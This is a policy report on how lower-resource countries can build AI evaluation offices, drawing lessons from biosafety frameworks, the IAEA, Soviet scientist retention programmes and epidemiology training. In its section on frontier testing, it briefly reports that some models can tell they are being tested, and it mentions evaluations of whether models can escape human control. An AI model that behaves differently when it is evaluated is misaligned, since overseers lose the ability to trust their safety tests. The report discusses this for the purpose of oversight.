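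Translating an English test is a shortcut that is better than having no test, but a translated question about chest pain may assume a family doctor and an ambulance when the patient has a community health worker and a motorcycle. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, from a coalition that works on language data, sums up the problem as "Translation is not representation." Written questions can also be the wrong format. González Senosiain (2026), in *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, reported that a speaker at a summit in Accra in September 2026 called language technology in Ghana "a voice problem". If patients will send voice messages, the test needs recordings of people of different ages and accents, preferably made over poor phone connections.

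Most of the cost of testing models in several languages is graders' time. If a country puts 1,000 questions in each of five languages to four models, it has 20,000 answers to grade. At two minutes each, grading takes about 670 hours, or four months of one person's work, and twice that if a second speaker grades everything. The second grader is worth having, because an Indian audit of speech recognition cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that the quality of the labels could distort the results. Computing for 20,000 short answers costs little by comparison, and an ordinary paid account gives enough access.

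Countries can share this work most easily because languages cross borders. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes common test sets for more than 25 African languages. Kenya and Tanzania could jointly write Kiswahili questions about malaria and keep them private. Each country would still need its own questions about its benefits rules.

### Monitoring systems in use

An AI system that passed its checks at purchase can fail later because the vendor updates it or the population it is used on changes. Staff may also come to trust it too much. Monitoring should show a government when to repair, restrict or switch off a system, and it starts with a list of the systems in use.

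Few governments have such a list. The best inventory for any region in the Global South covers Latin America, where researchers documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Sixty per cent of them date from the past four years, and the researchers mostly could not establish who ran them or whether they were still running. By comparison, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across the Global South over ten years, or ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

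These two numbers do not give a coverage rate, because some of the 234 algorithms may be abandoned or trivial, and three of the twenty published audits examined commercial face and speech services in India. Even if all twenty had examined Latin American government systems, they would have covered less than 9 per cent of the list.

Good monitoring often depends more on records than on AI expertise. The city of Buenos Aires could legally use its facial recognition system only to search for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, experts working under a court order found that its operators had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The experts needed a log of searches, the list, and a judge who could make the city hand them over.

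Without such powers, outsiders have to rely on public information. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the province of Salta. The laboratory reconstructed the system from its published method and found that the training data was contaminated. It could do this only because the developers had described their work.

For these reasons, each country should monitor its own AI systems. A foreign institute cannot demand a ministry's logs, and the ministry is unlikely to offer them. Countries can still share what they learn. At Bridgetown, Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua. If one country's pension chatbot starts inventing rules, a report of the incident could warn neighbours that may have bought the same product.

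### Testing the strongest models for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in computer networks, help someone make a pathogen, or escape human control. They were the core work of the first AI safety institutes, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the American think tank IAPS. Those institutes had no regulatory powers, so even they could not order a developer to withhold a model.

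A small state has even less influence over the developer. If testers found that a new model could break into banks, its government could warn the banks, restrict access to the model and ask for help, whether or not the testers were its own.

The work is also expensive and difficult. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new institutes at $10 million, with staffs of a few dozen. That budget is roughly ten times what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme has for an average country in a year. Testers need specialists whom banks and intelligence agencies also want to hire, and they often need the developer's permission. The UN panel, whose report Naliaka (2026) summarises in *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, found that some models can tell they are being tested. A reassuring result from a small team with limited access is therefore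 weak evidence that a model is safe.

Most lower-resource states will have to rely on others for this work or share it, though models with published weights are a partial exception. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two Global South members in the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya and Singapore, and Singapore is a high-income country.

### How a country gets its AI

The balance between these jobs depends on where a country's AI comes from. In its November 2026 brief, the UN panel says countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel advises starting from the problem, the resources and national priorities, and then choosing the technology. It reports documented benefits from narrow systems in health and agriculture, but considers the economy-wide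 gains from frontier models (the most capable ones) still uncertain.

The tests a country needs depend on whether it rents, adapts or builds its AI models. A government that rents a foreign model has to repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model, which the supplier may do without notice. One that adapts an open model cannot rely on the original developer's safety results, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. One that builds its own model has no earlier developer's test results to draw on.

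The panel found that data and the rules for managing it are the most reusable investment and currently the scarcest. It also thinks countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. They can use the same data for testing, but only if they set part of it aside before training. For example, a country that trains its model on every Kiswahili health question it has collected will have none left for testing.

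The panel is too optimistic in arguing that countries can sidestep many AI risks by taking the narrower routes and putting guardrails on any frontier models they deploy. A model for spotting cashew disease will not write malware, but narrow models can still be risky, as the child-welfare model was. Choosing narrow systems also does nothing to protect a country from what other people do with powerful ones.

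### Deployed systems or frontier models first?

There is a real disagreement about where a country with little money should begin.

The case for evaluating deployed systems is that they are harming people now and those people's own government can act. The searches in Buenos Aires took place, and the child-welfare model sent out lists every month. The state can afford to check such systems, can obtain the data, and has the power to switch them off. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that nobody else is doing this work, since the new institutes concentrate on frontier models. Brazil allots less than 0.5 per cent of its $4.25 billion AI plan to oversight and governance, or at most about $21 million through 2028.

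Galdon Clavell and Magaard found something to improve in every system they examined, but this is limited evidence because they run an auditing business. The problems they count also range from an unbalanced set of coffee photographs to a model that scores children who were not in its training data. Their account of the institutes is too sweeping, because the 2025 joint test in which Kenya took part dealt with fraud, a harm people already suffer, in Kiswahili and other languages.

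The case for starting with frontier models is stronger than is sometimes acknowledged. A country could audit every algorithm its ministries own and still have its banks disabled by an AI agent run from abroad. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to misuse because it is less able to limit the damage. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

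The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is an objection to starting with documented harms, because that rule will always put the worst new risks last. There is also a political argument, since governments are now negotiating how to manage frontier AI. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the UN's July 2026 dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Without their own testers, they will have to rely on other countries' evidence in those negotiations.

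The choice depends largely on whether another country's test can replace a local one. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds that a model can write working attacks on banking software, the finding also applies in Ghana, because the model is the same. But testers in London can't find out whether Ghana's benefits system rejects eligible people. So even someone who thinks frontier risks are much larger could sensibly spend a small country's first evaluation money on systems deployed within its borders.

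That reasoning fails if the institutes keep their findings to themselves or are too close to the companies to be trusted. IAPS notes that critics have raised the second worry. Lower-resource states would then need an independent tester that they control together. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes such an institute for Africa. Split equally among the African Union's 55 members, a budget of $10 million a year would cost each about $180,000.

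For an office of six evaluators, this suggests putting four on purchases and systems in use, one on organising language tests with neighbouring countries, and one on following frontier tests run by others and joining them where possible. The last post is worth keeping, though it will look like the easiest to cut, because somebody has to be able to tell the cabinet what a foreign institute's warning about a new model means for the country's own banks and hospitals. India and Brazil, each spending more than a billion dollars on AI, could reasonably do much more of the frontier work themselves.

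## Writing rules and setting up an office that uses them

An office that monitors AI systems already in use needs a legal power to obtain their logs, since the ministries that run the systems may refuse to provide them. Somebody has to draft the rule that grants this power, get it approved, decide which ministry the office belongs to and pay its staff.

GMO biosafety assistance was a large trial of this work. In the 2000s the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped more than 120 countries write national biosafety frameworks, with money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental work in poorer countries. Evaluators went back several times over the next fifteen years.

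### A toolkit for a hundred countries

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government that receives an application to import a modified seed must assess the risk, consult the public, decide, and post its decision in a shared online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. In November 2000 the GEF's council approved $26.1 million to prepare up to 100 countries for this, and it later paid for more countries. UNEP counts 124 participants, while later evaluators count 123.

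Every country got the same 18-month plan. In the first six months, the government appointed a full-time coordinator and a committee from the ministries concerned, who listed the country's laws, laboratories and modified crops. They spent the next six months on consultation and workshops, and the last six drafting the framework, usually with a law. UNEP explained each step in a set of written modules called the "toolkit". The GEF paid an average of $145,000 per country, and governments added about $75,000.

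The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006) concluded that the project had sped up ratification of the protocol. It drew on visits to 11 countries, telephone interviews in eight more, and the 38 frameworks that countries had finished by June 2005. Of the 38 countries with finished frameworks, 31 had ratified, and countries still working on theirs had been slower to do so. The project probably did help, but the comparison is weak evidence because a government that is keen on a treaty is likely to both ratify it and finish its paperwork early. Ratification also doesn't show that a country can enforce its rules, since a government can ratify without having any inspectors.

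The timetable was far too short. Countries that had finished by August 2005 took 28 months on average, and 32 months in Africa. These were the quickest, so the average for all countries would be longer. UNEP's staff also had too many countries to cover. One regional coordinator was responsible for 39, though not all at the same time. By August 2005 project staff had never visited 23 of the 120 countries then involved, and had visited 62 only once. For a considerable time nobody on the team had a legal background, although much of the work was drafting laws.

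The toolkit was supposed to make up for some of this. In an email survey, 79 per cent of respondents called it useful, but only 102 of about 540 people replied. The reviewers heard less favourable views in their own interviews, and they rated the toolkit's fit with national needs as low in seven of 11 countries. Several modules arrived too late to help. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office later summarised the toolkit findings, adding that users complained of too little money, too few staff and ministries that did not work together.

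The uniform plan worked well in countries that already had some kind of biosafety system, but much less well where scientists and lawyers were scarce. All the new draft laws called for a full scientific advisory committee and new institutions. In 62 per cent of the countries examined for scientific capacity, the reviewers found so little that staffing these bodies would be a serious problem. Many of these countries would first encounter modified organisms in shipments of food, often food aid. The reviewers thought that a shorter law covering the most urgent needs might have suited them better.

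They also found that fewer than 40 per cent of the frameworks covered penalties for illegal shipments. They warned of "paper compliance", or checkbox compliance. UNEP staff told them of two countries that had completed comprehensive frameworks but had not yet received any applications.

*Terminal Evaluation Review form* (Watts, 2017), a GEF check on a later evaluation, reports that the project took six years instead of three and a half, and that 98 countries had finished their frameworks by its end. During the project, its managers had reduced the aim to completing a draft, dropping the machinery to apply it. Evaluators scored 37 of the frameworks and rated 14 below "moderately satisfactory".

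No link was found between the money spent in a country and the quality of its framework. This suggests that money was not the main constraint, but the sums only ranged from about $100,000 to $200,000. If UNEP gave more to struggling countries, that would also hide any effect.

### Laws on file, decisions missing

Some countries went on to a second stage, in which they were supposed to put the framework into practice. Reddy and Risoli (2012), in *Terminal Evaluation of Selected UNEP-GEF Biosafety Implementation Projects*, assessed the projects in fifteen of them. Each project ran for three or four years, and the average GEF grant was $620,000. Fourteen of the countries had passed a law, and Uganda had a draft. Reddy and Risoli rated the projects satisfactory overall but the sustainability of the results only "moderately likely", because governments might lose interest, some institutions were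 still unsettled and budgets were shrinking. Many of the countries had also received few or no applications under the new system.

An annex to the evaluation shows what each country had posted in the Biosafety Clearing-House by February 2012. The table covers the eight countries outside China and the European Union. EU members rely partly on EU-level decisions, which the annex seems to leave out.

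| Country | Biosafety law passed | Laws, regulations and guidance posted | Decisions posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 2008 | 3 | 0 |
| Cameroon | 2003 | 2 | 0 |
| Cuba | 1999 | 11 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2009 | 4 | 1 |
| Moldova | 2003 | 6 | 0 |
| Namibia | 2006 | 1 | 0 |
| Uganda | none | 0 | 0 |
| Vietnam | 2010 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | 31 | 4 |

China had posted 23 decisions according to the annex and 43 according to the country fact sheet. One of these documents probably has the numbers of decisions and laws swapped. By either count, China had posted several times as many decisions as the other fourteen countries combined.

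The count of four decisions is an underestimate. Cuba reported a field trial of modified maize that it had never posted, and GEF reviewers found in 2006 that countries in general were not posting everything they should. But even five times as many would be only 20 decisions in eight countries over most of a decade.

Risoli and Niggebrügge (2016), in *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"*, estimated that 25 to 30 per cent of all participating countries had moved steadily towards applying their frameworks. Another 25 to 30 per cent had taken no significant steps. The rest had something in place, such as a law or a named authority, but lacked regulations, procedures or support from other ministries. Of the 37 governments sampled, only 11 reported a regular budget allocation for the work, and eight more reported one "to some extent".

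UNEP's evaluation office commissioned both evaluations, and Risoli worked on both, so they are not independent of each other. Watts reviewed the second for the donor, lowered its outcome rating by one grade, and agreed that the results were "moderately unlikely" to last.

### Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda

Ghana took part in the framework project from 2002 to 2004 and had a draft law by the end. Parliament passed the law in 2011, creating the National Biosafety Authority, which started work in 2015. A second GEF grant, of $636,364, began in 2012 to strengthen the biosafety system, before the authority, its main institution, had started work. The project had spent 56 per cent of the grant when it closed.

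*Terminal Evaluation of the Global Environmental Facility / UN Environment Project* (Risoli, 2018) describes the authority as it was in October 2017. It still had to recruit a technical director and a head of finance, and its staff were on loan from other bodies and lacked clear terms of reference. The office needed more computers and a proper internet connection, and the laboratory equipment was in storage at another agency. The regulations under the 2011 law were awaiting approval. Risoli still rated the project satisfactory and its results likely to last. He blamed the delays mostly on changes of government, bureaucratic inertia and the controversy over modified crops. These were outside the managers' control, but a donor who read only the ratings would get a very misleading picture of the office.

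Ghana's more useful rule was a modest regulation on laboratory work and confined field trials, which the government issued in 2007 under the existing law of its scientific research council. It authorised five trials under this regulation, and four were still running when Risoli visited. In 2022, 18 years after the first draft of the biosafety law, the authority finally used its powers under that law to approve an insect-resistant cowpea for farmers to grow.

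Tanzania's 2009 regulations discouraged researchers from applying by making anyone who introduced a modified organism liable for any harm, even without fault. After the government relaxed the rule for research in 2015, scientists planted the country's first confined trial of modified maize in 2016. The agriculture ministry ordered a halt in 2018, and its minister cancelled such trials altogether in 2021, although the Vice President's Office was responsible for biosafety. An office can have rules and a real case to decide and still lose control of the outcome to a stronger ministry.

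Uganda approved a biosafety policy in 2008 but had no biosafety law. Its parliament passed a bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, and President Museveni refused to sign either. In the meantime, its science council has allowed trials of genetically modified bananas, cassava and maize under guidelines that rest on older law. Uganda therefore has more practical experience than several countries with complete frameworks, though none of its modified crops has reached farmers.

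### Isomorphic mimicry and premature load-bearing

Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study why governments fail to carry out their own policies, have two ideas that help explain this record. They call the first "isomorphic mimicry", after the way a harmless snake gains protection by looking like a venomous one. A government office can likewise gain money and respectability by copying the look of a working institution, including its law, committee, logo and annual report. If donors reward the look, the result is checkbox compliance.

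The Biosafety Clearing-House has a section where countries list their biosafety experts, and nobody checks the entries. Reviewers from the Global Environment Facility (GEF) noticed that some countries with very little technical capacity had listed dozens of experts, while India and Malaysia, which have plenty, had listed none.

Their second idea is "premature load-bearing", which means giving an organisation tasks before it can do them. The damage can go beyond the failed tasks. If a law requires a full risk assessment within 90 days and the office has one biologist, the biologist will either miss every deadline or learn to sign forms without reading the files, a habit that is hard to undo when more staff arrive.

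There are good objections to using these ideas as a verdict on biosafety.

Copying rules can work, and it seems to do little harm where capable people are ready to apply them. Poland and the Czech Republic adopted EU biosafety directives wholesale when they joined the union, and Reddy and Risoli put both among the four countries with fully working systems. Both countries already had strong research institutes, and EU bodies shared the work of assessing risks.

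An office without cases may still be sound, since companies had little commercial interest in several of these countries. Reddy and Risoli make this point about Estonia and Slovakia, whose systems they considered solid but barely used.

Mimicry is also hard to rule out early on. In 2012 Ghana had a law and a grant but no regulatory authority, and an observer could reasonably have called this pure mimicry. Ten years later the authority was approving crops. Uganda's record also suggests that laws have practical effects, since its scientists had the skills and still could not get a crop to farmers.

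The objections suggest that counting laws or decisions is not enough to tell whether a framework is a sham or just off to a slow start. How a country handles an actual case is better evidence, but many countries with frameworks had not yet had one.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a company has to ask before it sends a modified seed for planting, so applications come to the biosafety office. AI vendors usually don't have to ask anyone, and researchers had to search for the algorithms that Latin American governments use. An AI office that waits for applications will therefore look idle for years while the systems it should be checking are already in use. If it announces that it will check all of them, it will have far more work than six people can do.

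### The IAEA's Model Project

The IAEA faced a similar problem with radiation, and it started with more work waiting. By the early 1990s many of the states that received its help had hospitals and factories full of radiation sources and no proper control over them. In the mid-1990s it began a Model Project to strengthen radiation protection, with about fifty countries at first and more than eighty later. Each country had a plan built around the same five milestones:

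1. A regulatory system, including a law, an authority, an inventory of radiation sources, and working procedures for licensing and inspection.
2. Control of the doses that workers receive.
3. Control of the doses that patients receive.
4. Protection of the public, including the handling of radioactive waste.
5. Plans for emergencies.

The order was sensible, because an authority that does not know where the sources are cannot protect the people who work near them. Also, passing a law was only part of the first milestone, so a country could not reach it with documents alone. The IAEA gave regulators software for recording each source, its licence and its inspections, so a new inspector had a list of places to visit.

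By 2001 most of the participating countries had a law and an authority, but by the IAEA's own count only about half had a working system for licensing and controlling radioactive sources, and many were far from the later milestones. In June 2002 the agency warned that more than 100 countries might lack adequate means to prevent or detect the theft of radioactive material. The milestones did not close the gap between having a law and applying it, but they made it visible, because a country without an inventory or inspections had not reached the first milestone.

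The comparison with the biosafety frameworks is not quite fair to UNEP, because the IAEA had more time and its inspectors could use an agreed international standard with dose limits. AI evaluators have no such limits yet. But starting with an inventory, and counting a milestone only when somebody is using the system, carry over to AI easily.

### AI strategies, institutes and regulators

The Global Index on Responsible AI suggests that national AI strategies resemble the biosafety frameworks of 2005. Regulations have also lagged behind laws, as they did in biosafety. Peru passed an AI law in July 2023 and approved the regulations in September 2025. That was faster than Namibia, which passed its biosafety law in 2006 and still had only draft regulations in 2012.

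The bodies that governments have set up differ a great deal in what they can do.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff and regularly tests leading models but, like the other early institutes, has no regulatory powers. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres around a government hub, and it has no such powers either. Kenya published a strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025, but it alone does not allow anyone to inspect a system or switch it off. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since the AI Act lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies.

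An institute without legal powers can still get faults fixed if developers voluntarily act on what its technical team finds. But that depends on developers wanting to keep their relationship with the institute, and they have more reason to do so with a British institute than with a Zambian one.

In lower- and middle-income countries, the offices that have issued decisions are mostly existing data protection regulators. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a daily fine if it disobeyed, and let the company resume the following month after it agreed to changes. In 2023 Kenya's data protection office told Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human, to stop collecting data, and in 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete what it had collected. Testing models is not the job of either regulator,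 but both had a statute, complaints from the public and a practice of writing decisions that a court could review.

A lower-resource state may do better to put its first AI evaluators inside a body that already has powers, such as the data protection regulator, the auditor general or the procurement authority. The GEF reviewers regretted that few countries had extended their customs, plant-health or environmental systems to cover modified organisms. Of the 17 draft laws they examined, nine overrode existing laws or deferred to them in general terms, and 12 did not specify which other laws might apply or conflict.

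Borrowing an existing regulator's powers has drawbacks. A data protection regulator can act on misuse of personal data but may have no authority over a landslide warning system that gives false alarms, and its director may treat AI as a distraction. A state will probably need its own AI rules eventually, and they will be better if the people drafting them have handled a dozen cases and know which powers they lacked. A first version could be a two- or three-page regulation covering who may demand logs and test data, how quickly a ministry must reply, who decides, who hears appeals, and what happens if the ministry ignores the decision.

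### A test for the first two years

A donor or finance minister needs a way to judge a new office before ten years have passed. The deadlines below are a proposal for an office of about six people, drawn mainly from what went wrong in the biosafety projects. They do not require a new AI law, a national strategy, an advisory committee or a website. Ghana needed seven years to pass its biosafety law, so an office that had to have a statute in two years could fail for reasons unrelated to its work.

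- **Month 3.** The office has a head and at least two people who can run a test. If they are on loan, their home ministries have agreed in writing to release them for two years.
- **Month 6.** The office, or a regulator working with it, has used an existing law or contract to obtain documents about one AI system.
- **Month 12.** The staff have listed the AI systems in one ministry and finished a written check of one of them without an outside expert doing the analysis.
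- **Month 18.** Somebody has done something differently because of a check. A ministry has refused or delayed a purchase, a vendor has repaired a fault, or an official has switched a system off.
- **Month 24.** The staff have gone back to see whether that change lasted. They have published their reasons for at least one decision that another part of government disliked, and the next national budget includes their salaries.

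The month 18 deadline is the most important because an office can meet the others by checking harmless systems and approving them all. Even so, the number of refusals should not become a target, because a ministry that improves its purchases after talking to the office will give it less to refuse.

Some offices may find no suitable case in time, perhaps because the ministry they chose has bought nothing. The donor can then give them a file for a fictional benefits system whose training data omits an age group and whose contract forbids access to logs. The staff have to process it as if it were real, writing to actual ministries that have agreed to take part. The donor records how long the decision takes, which ministries reply and whether anybody spots the two faults. The exercise takes a few weeks of work and shows whether an office without cases could handle one. UNEP's evaluators could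 not tell this for countries whose systems had never had a real application.

At the start, the office should also limit its work to one ministry and about six checks a year. If a cabinet asks it to certify every AI system in government in its first year, the director should refuse, and the donor should support the refusal.

The remedy for an office that misses these deadlines depends on the reason. If it cannot fill its posts, more drafting will not help, and it would do better to move its few staff into a larger regulator. If ministries ignore its letters, it needs a minister or an auditor general willing to sign them. If it has capable staff and cooperative ministries but keeps running into gaps in the law, the country is ready to write a new law, and the office's evaluators will be able to say what should be in it.

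## Training evaluators and keeping them

A new AI office needs people who can run a test by its third month, and banks, telephone companies and foreign laboratories want to hire the same people. Evaluators who resign from a ministry usually join a local company or a foreign-funded project, or move abroad. The ministry loses a person each time, but the loss to the country differs. Someone who joins a local bank may spend ten years testing its fraud models. Someone who joins a donor's project may work on the same problems as before, but to the donor's priorities and only until the grant ends. Someone who emigrates may return, advise from a distance or lose touch. Any of these people can be counted as retained or lost, so the definition behind a retention rate is the first thing to check.

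### How many people an office ends up with

If r people join an office each year and a share q of its staff leaves, the office grows until as many people leave as join. With N staff, that happens when qN = r, so the office settles at

N = r / q

An office that hires five people a year can sustain a staff of 20 if a quarter leave each year, or 50 if a tenth leave. The difference takes years to appear. The table below shows the average number of staff in such an office, starting from empty and counted just after each year's recruits arrive.

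| Years of hiring | Staff if 25% leave each year | Staff if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 32.6 |
| Long run | 20 | 50 |

A donor visiting after two years could not tell the two offices apart. In the long run, though, they differ even more in experience than in headcount. The office that loses a quarter of its staff each year has about 11 people with at least two years' experience, and the other has about 40.

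The formula assumes that q is constant, but people tend to leave in bursts, for example when a course ends. Chance also matters in a small office. If each of six evaluators has a 25 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, three or more will leave in about one year in six. Friends often leave together, so the risk of losing several at once is probably higher.

### Paying Soviet scientists to stay in civilian work

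The largest attempt to keep specialists where they were came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Between 30,000 and 75,000 scientists had worked on Soviet weapons of mass destruction, according to Christoff's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in 1992, and it began work in Moscow in 1994. Scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre funded those it approved. By 2012 it had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), which works out to less than $12,000 per participant.

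The number of participants is close to the highest estimate of the whole Soviet weapons workforce, so either the centre reached almost everyone or many participants had never worked on weapons. The second is more likely, because US auditors found that a sister programme often paid scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons (reported in Digges 2008). A 1995 audit summarised by the National Academies found that the centre's grants didn't necessarily cover all of a scientist's time, and that most recipients kept their jobs at institutes that still did weapons work.

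The best-known evidence on whether Western money changed scientists' plans comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), which surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. In a lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball reported that 21 per cent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the rest.

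Ball concluded that "the programs work". The survey is weaker evidence than that, for several reasons.

- Considering a move is much easier than moving. Nobody knew how many scientists had gone to countries of concern, even among the roughly 300 who had emigrated from the Soviet bioweapons complex, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.
- Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out many of the people who worried Western governments most.
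- The US State Department's programme for the centre paid for the survey.
- Grant winners were probably stronger scientists with better prospects at home and in the West, so they might have been less interested in Iran anyway. The fairest comparison would be with unsuccessful applicants, but these were only 12 per cent of the sample, about 70 people. A percentage based on so few people has a margin of error of about ten points.

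*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) has a much better design. In 1993 George Soros gave $500, about a year's pay at the time, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, they needed three publications since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists who just qualified with very similar scientists who just missed. She estimated that, among scientists near the cutoff, the grant raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from 50 per cent. Just qualifying raised the chance of receiving a grant by only 15 points, so the estimate comes from a small part of the sample and may be far off. The version published in 2017 still finds that the grants induced scientists to stay in science.

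For an AI programme, where the grant worked is more useful to know than how large its effects were. Outside Moscow it kept people in science. In Moscow, where scientists had other jobs and funders to turn to, it had no detectable effect on whether they stayed in science. It did seem to reduce emigration from Moscow, but not from elsewhere. A second grant, for the research teams of the best scientists, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept the team leaders publishing and so employable in the West. An AI evaluator with a good internet connection is more like a scientist in Moscow than one in Novosibirsk, so a modest supplement will probably achieve less than it did in 1993.

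Foreign funders had put about $1 billion into the research labs by the time Russia decided to leave the centre, The Moscow Times (2011) reported. The centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. It probably helped many institutes through the worst of the 1990s, but it only had to support them until the Russian state could pay its scientists again. Keeping evaluators is harder for a ministry that will never match private salaries.

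### Training epidemiologists inside their ministries

Field Epidemiology Training Programs teach health officials to investigate outbreaks. They began in 1980 with help from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and have more than 22,000 alumni, according to *Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh* (Khader, Al Nsour and colleagues, 2026). In the two-year advanced course, trainees spend about a quarter of their time in class and the rest working under supervision, usually for a health ministry, on real outbreaks and disease data.

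*Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa* (Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues, 2010) reported where the 261 people who entered the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programmes up to 2004 had ended up. The programmes' administrators had kept track of them by email and telephone.

| Where the graduates were | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 105 | 40% |
| Local government and other ministries | 21 | 8% |
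| Universities at home | 25 | 10% |
| Non-governmental organisations at home | 40 | 15% |
| International agencies at home | 24 | 9% |
| Private companies at home | 8 | 3% |
| Abroad | 25 | 10% |
| Died or could not be traced | 13 | 5% |

Mukanga and colleagues reported that 85 per cent of graduates were working in their home country, which they counted as the retention rate. Excluding universities, 48 per cent worked for some part of government. Non-governmental organisations and international agencies, many of which depend on donor funding, had hired two and a half times as many graduates as had gone abroad. The private sector had hired hardly any, though it would surely hire more AI evaluators than outbreak investigators.

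These figures give a rough idea of turnover. If all the graduates had started in the health ministry and had finished the course five to seven years earlier on average, then 12 to 17 per cent must have left the ministry each year for 40 per cent to remain. At that rate, five recruits a year would sustain a staff of about 30 to 40. The true turnover was probably lower, because some graduates had started in local government.

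Retention also varied by cohort. Of the 26 people in Zimbabwe's first five cohorts, 11 were in the country, 11 were abroad and four had died, while everyone in the last four cohorts was still in the country. The programme may have improved, or the later graduates may not have had time to leave, and one count of each cohort isn't enough to tell which. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80 per cent of recent graduates worldwide still work for their health ministry or its equivalent. That figure may also be high because the graduates are recent, since a programme that lost 15 per cent of its graduates a year would still have 85 per cent of them after one year.

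Other countries' figures depend just as much on who is counted. In South Africa, 59 of the 66 graduates who had both a job and the programme's master's degree were working in the country in 2017, according to *South Africa field epidemiology training program*. Four of the other seven were foreigners who had gone home, so retention was better than the figure suggests. But 87 people had finished the training, and the figure leaves out those without the degree or a job. In Papua New Guinea, *Building public health capacity* reported that 38 of the 49 graduates who answered a survey worked for the government, and 26 others did not answer.

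Yemen had the worst losses to donors. *Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program* (Abduljalil, Al Kohlani and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19 of the programme's 43 graduates were working for organisations such as the WHO, UNICEF and Save the Children. A senior official blamed the war and the better pay. Foreign money also covered the programme's salaries and trainees' stipends, so donors were paying to train people whom other donors then hired. Some of these graduates were probably still fighting cholera in Yemen, which was better for the country than if they had left, but the ministry could no longer tell them what to work on.

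Mukanga and colleagues suggest four reasons for their high figure:

1. The health ministry co-owned the programme.
2. Graduates had defined posts to move into.
3. Trainees learned in the conditions they would later work in.
4. They got to know senior officials, in Zimbabwe through monthly presentations to the ministry.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Applicants also needed two years' work experience, so most already had a career and a family in the country. Comparing them with new medical graduates, about 40 per cent of whom leave Africa, may overstate the training's effect on retention.

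Some further evidence suggests that a clear career path helps keep graduates. Doctors, who had the clearest path, stayed in their country slightly more often than other graduates in both programmes. *Public health emergency response through field epidemiology training and rapid response teams* reports that South Africa's health departments had no clear career path for graduates, and that many later joined private organisations. AI evaluators employed under general IT job titles will face the same lack of a career path.

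People who train while in post still have to do their regular work, and budgets rarely account for this. *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems* reported that 13 of 30 trainees dropped out of Papua New Guinea's advanced course. Six of the nine who gave a reason blamed the extra work from Covid-19.

### Training people abroad

The IAEA had no systematic way of tracking its former fellows when GAO reviewed the programme, so the best evidence on whether people trained abroad go home and stay there comes from TDR, a tropical disease research programme based at the WHO. Since 1999, TDR has sent researchers from poorer countries to companies and institutes abroad for placements of about a year.

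Vahedi, Assefa and colleagues (2026), in *From fellows to leaders*, surveyed TDR's alumni in late 2025, a median of seven years after their fellowship. Of the 88 who replied, 62 (70 per cent) lived in their own country and 19 (22 per cent) in a rich one, mostly for doctoral study or research fellowships, so some may yet return. Another 38 living alumni did not reply or had no working email address. Depending on where they live, the share at home could be anywhere from 49 to 79 per cent. The survey was meant for fellows who had returned to poorer countries after the fellowship, so it may have missed any who never went back.

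Only eight of the 88 fellows worked for a health ministry or government agency, the same number as before the fellowship. This is a warning for anyone who would staff a regulator by sending people abroad, though not a failure by TDR, which trains researchers. The fellows' most common problem on returning was a lack of research funding, which 40 per cent reported. An evaluator who comes home to an office without computing time would face a similar problem.

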